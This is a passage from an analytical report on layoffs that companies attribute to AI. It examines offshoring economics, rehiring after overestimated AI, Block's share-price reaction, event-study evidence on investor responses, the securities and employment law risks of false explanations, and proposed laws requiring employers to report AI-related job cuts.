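*n* × *g* > *F*,

where *g* is the yearly saving per job and *F* is the yearly cost of running the arrangement, such as managing the contract and correcting mistakes. AI that makes remote workers more capable increases *g*, but AI that reduces the number of workers needed lowers *n*. Take 100 jobs with a saving of A$60,000 each and running costs of A$4 million. Offshoring saves A$6 million and is worth doing. If AI halves the number of jobs, it saves only A$3 million and no longer covers its costs.

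Leigh made a similar point when he said that call centres in the Philippines and India were probably under the greatest threat from AI over the coming decades. That is reasonable for the long run, but the Philippine industry was still adding workers in 2025, so lower wages there evidently continued to attract companies.

### Mistake or pretext

A company that had hired too many people and used AI as an excuse to dismiss them would not need to fill the jobs again. Refilled jobs therefore tend to weaken the most common version of the critics' argument, though critics often treat them as proof that AI was never the reason for the cuts. If Careerminds is even roughly right about how many roles came back, over-hiring explains fewer of those layoffs than critics think.

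Refilled jobs are better explained by executives sincerely expecting too much of AI. According to Orgvue, 23% of companies that made layoffs had relied on general assumptions about AI rather than a specific analysis. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. People who overestimate AI that much will sometimes dismiss staff they still need. Betsy Summers of Forrester attributes these mistakes to managers overlooking work outside anyone's job description, such as building trust within a team, until the person who did it has left.

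A plan to use cheaper workers should leave different evidence. The employer would look for the contractor before announcing the cut, as Qantas did, and would have little reason to test whether AI could do the job. An employer that made a mistake would usually put a tool into use, see service worsen for some months and then hurry to find staff. Internal records of when these steps happened could settle many of these cases, but outsiders seldom see them.

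Some refilled jobs are evidence of neither. In the Robert Half survey, 39% of the managers who had reinstated roles cited increased business demand. A company whose chatbot works well may win more customers and then need more people. A company that cuts 100 jobs and refills 30 has still managed without the other 70. In the Careerminds survey, 66% of respondents said automation had successfully replaced some but not all of the roles, and 21% said it had replaced them fully without problems.

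The refilled jobs may not last either. An employer that rehired people in the spring because its software made too many mistakes could find by winter that the software has improved enough to replace them. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next year. That was a larger share than in 2025, though most of the 2025 predictions turned out to be wrong.

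## How investors and the law treat an AI explanation

Many people on both sides of the dispute assume that shareholders like layoffs blamed on AI. Kinder relies on this assumption to explain why executives mention AI, and Beaumont relies on it to explain why companies keep quiet about rehiring. Share prices offer little support for it, although the best-known case seems to fit it perfectly.

### Block's share price

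Block's shares jumped the day after Dorsey announced more than 4,000 job cuts. In their University of Sydney commentary, Riemer and Peter used the jump to illustrate a cynical reading of AI layoffs, in which investors reward a company for seeming "future-focused".

But investors learned several things at once. Block announced the layoffs along with its forecasts and quarterly results, which showed that gross profit had grown 24%. Block would also soon be paying far fewer people, which raises profit whatever the reason for the cut. It expects to save at least $800 million a year. If investors valued a lasting saving at ten times its yearly amount, that would add $8 billion to the company's value. Block was worth roughly $35 billion at the start of the year, judging by the share price and market value in *Jack Dorsey's Block Agrees to a Nearly Half-Billion-Dollar Investor Settlement* (Ehsan,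 2026). The saving alone could therefore justify a rise of more than 20%, even if investors placed no extra value on Block's use of AI.

The explanation could still matter, because a layoff's savings are worth less if the business suffers without the employees it cut. An executive who credits AI is telling investors that the business won't suffer, but so is one who admits hiring too many people. To show that investors reward the mention of AI, someone would have to compare the jump in Block's share price with the reaction to a similar layoff that the company explained differently.

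Block's shares can also move sharply without a large layoff. On 4 November, the day after the company published its third-quarter results, they closed 15.3% higher at $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026), a Slovak market report. Moadel (2026), in *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook*, attributed the rise to the results and the forecast. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Block had also told investors to expect operating income to grow 30% in 2027. Block told some employees on the same day that it was eliminating their roles, but it did not say how many, and that news is unlikely to have moved the price much.

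By 20 November, Block's shares had fallen to $69.66, about 8% below their price before the results. A week later they had recovered to $77.75, up 19.45% for the year. That return reflects everything that happened to Block in those eleven months, including rapid growth in its lending.

### Studies of many companies

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return you would expect given how the market moved. Researchers average the difference over many companies so that unrelated news about each one mostly cancels out.

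The number of companies matters a great deal. If unrelated news typically moves a share by 8% around a layoff announcement (an assumed figure, but many layoffs come out with quarterly results), the average for *n* companies has a standard error of about

8% / √*n*.

That is 1.7 percentage points for 23 companies and about 0.5 for 300. Researchers can't detect a typical effect of 1% or 2% from a single company such as Block, and they would struggle to detect it even with a couple of dozen companies.

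The largest sample comes from Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business and described his results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). He and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. The average stock return when companies announced AI-related layoffs was close to zero. Investors' reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases, though Ma named Block as an exception.

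Results would be "negative or close to zero" more than half the time even if AI layoffs had no effect, because roughly half of all shares do worse than expected on an ordinary day. The average is more informative than this last figure. It is good evidence that companies can't count on a reward for announcing such layoffs.

Ma thinks the response is muted because the layoffs have hidden costs. His team also analysed millions of Glassdoor reviews and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews overall. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI were also less productive. This could be because frightened employees use the tools poorly, as Ma argues, or because employees at struggling companies complain more about everything.

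An average near zero has simpler explanations. Investors may already have expected the cuts, as with Meta, whose plans Reuters reported nearly six weeks before the company confirmed them. The good and bad news in a layoff can also offset each other, because a layoff lowers costs but suggests that management is worried about sales.

In late 2025, investors seem to have treated layoff announcements as more bad news than good. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, matched recent announcements with companies' accounts and share prices, and found that the shares fell by 2% on average. Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, reported that the fall was larger for companies that cited restructuring, a reason investors used to welcome. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* (2025) describes the 2% as a shortfall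 against the broader market. Clifford doesn't say how many companies Goldman studied or over how many days it measured the fall.

Goldman's analysts suspected that investors didn't believe the companies. Most of the recent increase in layoffs came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Yet the companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital expenditure, debt and interest costs than others in their industries, and slower growth in profit. This is some of the better evidence for the sceptics because it comes from company accounts rather than statements by executives or hiring managers. But it is also consistent with companies cutting jobs to pay for AI, since their capital expenditure and debt would rise too. Goldman's category is also wider than AI, and its analysis predates the cuts at Block, Atlassian and Meta.

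A third set of figures is more widely quoted but much weaker. CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, by about 25% on average, briefs.co reported. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same figures, says in its headline that investors stopped believing the story long ago.

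The count can't support that. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 of 23 would fall about 34% of the time. The 25% average fall also leaves out the other ten companies. If those had gained 32.5% on average, the average change across all 23 would have been zero.

The tally's other weakness is that it follows each share for months. Nike's shares were down about 35% after it cut nearly 800 distribution jobs in January and cited automation, but 800 jobs are far too few to explain such a large fall at a company that big. Salesforce's shares had fallen roughly 32% since September 2025, a period that includes the sell-off in software companies. An event study uses a short window to keep out unrelated news.

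None of this research compares AI-attributed layoffs with otherwise similar layoffs that companies explained differently, so it can't show whether mentioning AI helps. A company whose shares fell 2% after it blamed AI might have seen them fall 5% if it had blamed weak sales.

A weaker version of Kinder's argument still holds, because it requires only that executives believe investors like the message. Block's jump was better known than the averages, so an executive planning a layoff in March could easily have expected investors to approve. If executives learn that investors don't reliably reward the message, they should be less tempted to use AI as an excuse, and an announcement that names AI will be somewhat better evidence that AI was the cause.

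### When a false reason could break the law

US securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about material facts. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, a standard the Supreme Court set in 1976. Shareholders who sue for fraud must also show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because of it.

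Whether a false reason for a layoff is material depends mostly on what it hides from investors. If a company lost a fifth of its orders, dismissed a fifth of its staff and told investors that AI agents now did the work, they would expect steady revenue and wider margins when revenue was about to fall. That lie would clearly be material. If the company had instead hired too many people, investors would forecast similar revenue and savings whichever reason it gave. The lie would matter less, though it could still be material if investors took it to mean that the company could make more cuts next year.

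The share-price research could make such a case harder to argue. Lawyers in securities cases use event studies to argue about whether a statement affected the share price. A company accused of AI washing could cite Ma's average as a sign that investors don't care much about the explanation, although a court would look mainly at the company's own shares.

A 1995 law gives forecasts extra protection. Shareholders generally can't win a private suit over a forecast if the company attached meaningful warnings to it, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. An executive who predicts that AI will do the work next year therefore takes less legal risk than one who claims that it does the work now. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about vague optimism, so Dorsey's claim that a smaller team with AI tools "can do more and do it better" would probably be hard to challenge.

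The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that enforces these laws, has already acted against AI washing in the older sense. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Those cases depended on whether the firms used AI as they had advertised, which the regulator could check. A case about a layoff would often depend on why executives decided to cut jobs, and they may have had several reasons.

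Some layoff announcements contain claims that a regulator could check. If a company tells investors that an AI system handles half of its customer calls, a regulator could compare that claim with the call records. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, warned that companies could face "serious repercussions" if financial regulators think they have misled investors about layoffs (Bracewell, 2026). He added that employees tend to know how much AI their employer uses. They would be obvious witnesses, and some former Block employees have already disputed Dorsey's account in the press.

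As of early December 2026, no regulator or shareholder appears to have brought a case accusing a company of falsely blaming layoffs on AI, though two cases look similar at first glance.

Block agreed in November to pay $442.5 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit in which Dorsey is a defendant. The shareholders say Cash App's growth depended on weak controls against money laundering and that duplicate and fraudulent accounts inflated its user numbers. Block admits no misconduct, and a judge still has to approve the deal. The settlement covers people who bought shares between February 2020 and August 2024 (secwatch.observer, *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action*, 2026). That period ended about 18 months before the layoffs.

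Shareholders who sued Block in January 2025 allege that its shares fell from a high of $289 to $46. Investors suing over the AI explanation would also need to show that it cost them money. They would struggle to do so, because Block's shares have risen in 2026 and nothing has come out to prove the explanation false. It also seems too early to read much into the lack of such cases, since the 2025 lawsuit covered statements that went back almost five years.

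In the other case, 26 employees whom Meta had selected for its May layoffs sued the company in July in federal court in California. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports their claim that Meta used AI systems, keystroke data and records of how much staff used AI tools to decide whom to dismiss. The layoffs allegedly hit employees on medical or parental leave disproportionately because they couldn't build up good scores. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions. Because the employees are challenging how Meta chose them, they could win even if its reasons for cutting 8,000 jobs were honest.

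A false explanation can also cause trouble under employment law. American employers can usually lay people off for any reason that isn't specifically illegal, so lying about the reason isn't normally an offence in itself. But if dismissed workers sue for discrimination, a court can treat a false explanation as evidence that the employer was hiding an illegal reason. Szamet told LeadDev that it "raises issues" when a company blames AI in public while saying internally that it wants to cut costs. For example, an employer that says AI replaced a team of older workers, then hires younger people to do the same work, would struggle to defend itself in court.

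### Proposals to make employers report AI-related cuts

Fraud law applies only after somebody has made a misleading statement, and it requires nothing of a company that never mentions AI. Several legislators want employers to report AI's effects whether or not they have told investors about them. Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and the labour market between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The table covers the main state measures and the two federal bills with reporting duties.

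| Measure | What employers would report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Layoffs, hiring and retraining linked to AI, every quarter | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and in the House in June 2026; not passed |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff | Introduced in December 2025; Senate hearing in July 2026; not passed |
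| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, every year | Passed by the legislature in June 2026; unsigned in late August |
| SB 951 (California) | Whether AI caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |

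The first of these, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), has attracted the most attention. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. It would cover federal agencies, publicly traded companies and some private ones, as Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* explains. The Labor Department would compile the answers into a public report, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

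The PREPARE Act relies less on employers. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) says its main aim is to add questions about AI to federal surveys and track how people move between occupations. Companies could choose whether to share data on their use of AI, but they would have to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

New York Governor Hochul had probably still not signed the new reporting bill in December, since the only current state rule Giella lists is the question on WARN notices. If Hochul signs the bill, the state will publish yearly results by industry, region and business size. California's law also requires a state agency to publish a quarterly summary of job losses caused by technology.

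GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Employers often can't, for the same reasons that Block's cut is hard to divide by cause. If a company cut 1,000 jobs, 250 because AI tools had replaced the workers and another 150 to pay for AI, it could honestly report 250 jobs "displaced" by AI or 400 lost "because of" it. If it had to report only whether AI was a factor in the layoff, it would answer yes, and a careless reader might then attribute all 1,000 job losses to AI. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research centre in Indiana, urged the senators at the July hearing to standardise the definitions so that "we compare apples to apples". That would make the answers more consistent, but managers would still have to guess what they would have done without AI.

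Employers can also avoid a duty to report AI layoffs by choosing their words. A company with that duty would have a reason to write only of "better tools", as Block did in November, and to tell the press that the cut was a restructuring. The laws in California and Connecticut partly prevent this by also covering other technology, but the resulting totals mix AI with older kinds of automation.

Most employers would probably not report AI's role in layoffs without a penalty for leaving it out, as New York's experience with its WARN form suggests.

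Still, a reporting duty could discourage AI washing even if the totals were unreliable. If a company credited AI in front of shareholders but told the government that AI played no part, a future plaintiff could compare the two statements. The company would therefore have to give both audiences the same account or be able to explain the difference. This works best if the government publishes each company's answers, or at least lets the SEC see them, because outsiders can't make the comparison from totals alone.

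Liya Palagashvili, a labour policy researcher at George Mason University, suggested at the hearing that the government collect information employers already have. Employers report wages to the state, and she wants them to also report each worker's occupation so that researchers can see which jobs are growing or shrinking. She would also link companies' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and pay. Such records could show which jobs a company had cut in a layoff it attributed to AI, without relying on executives' explanations.
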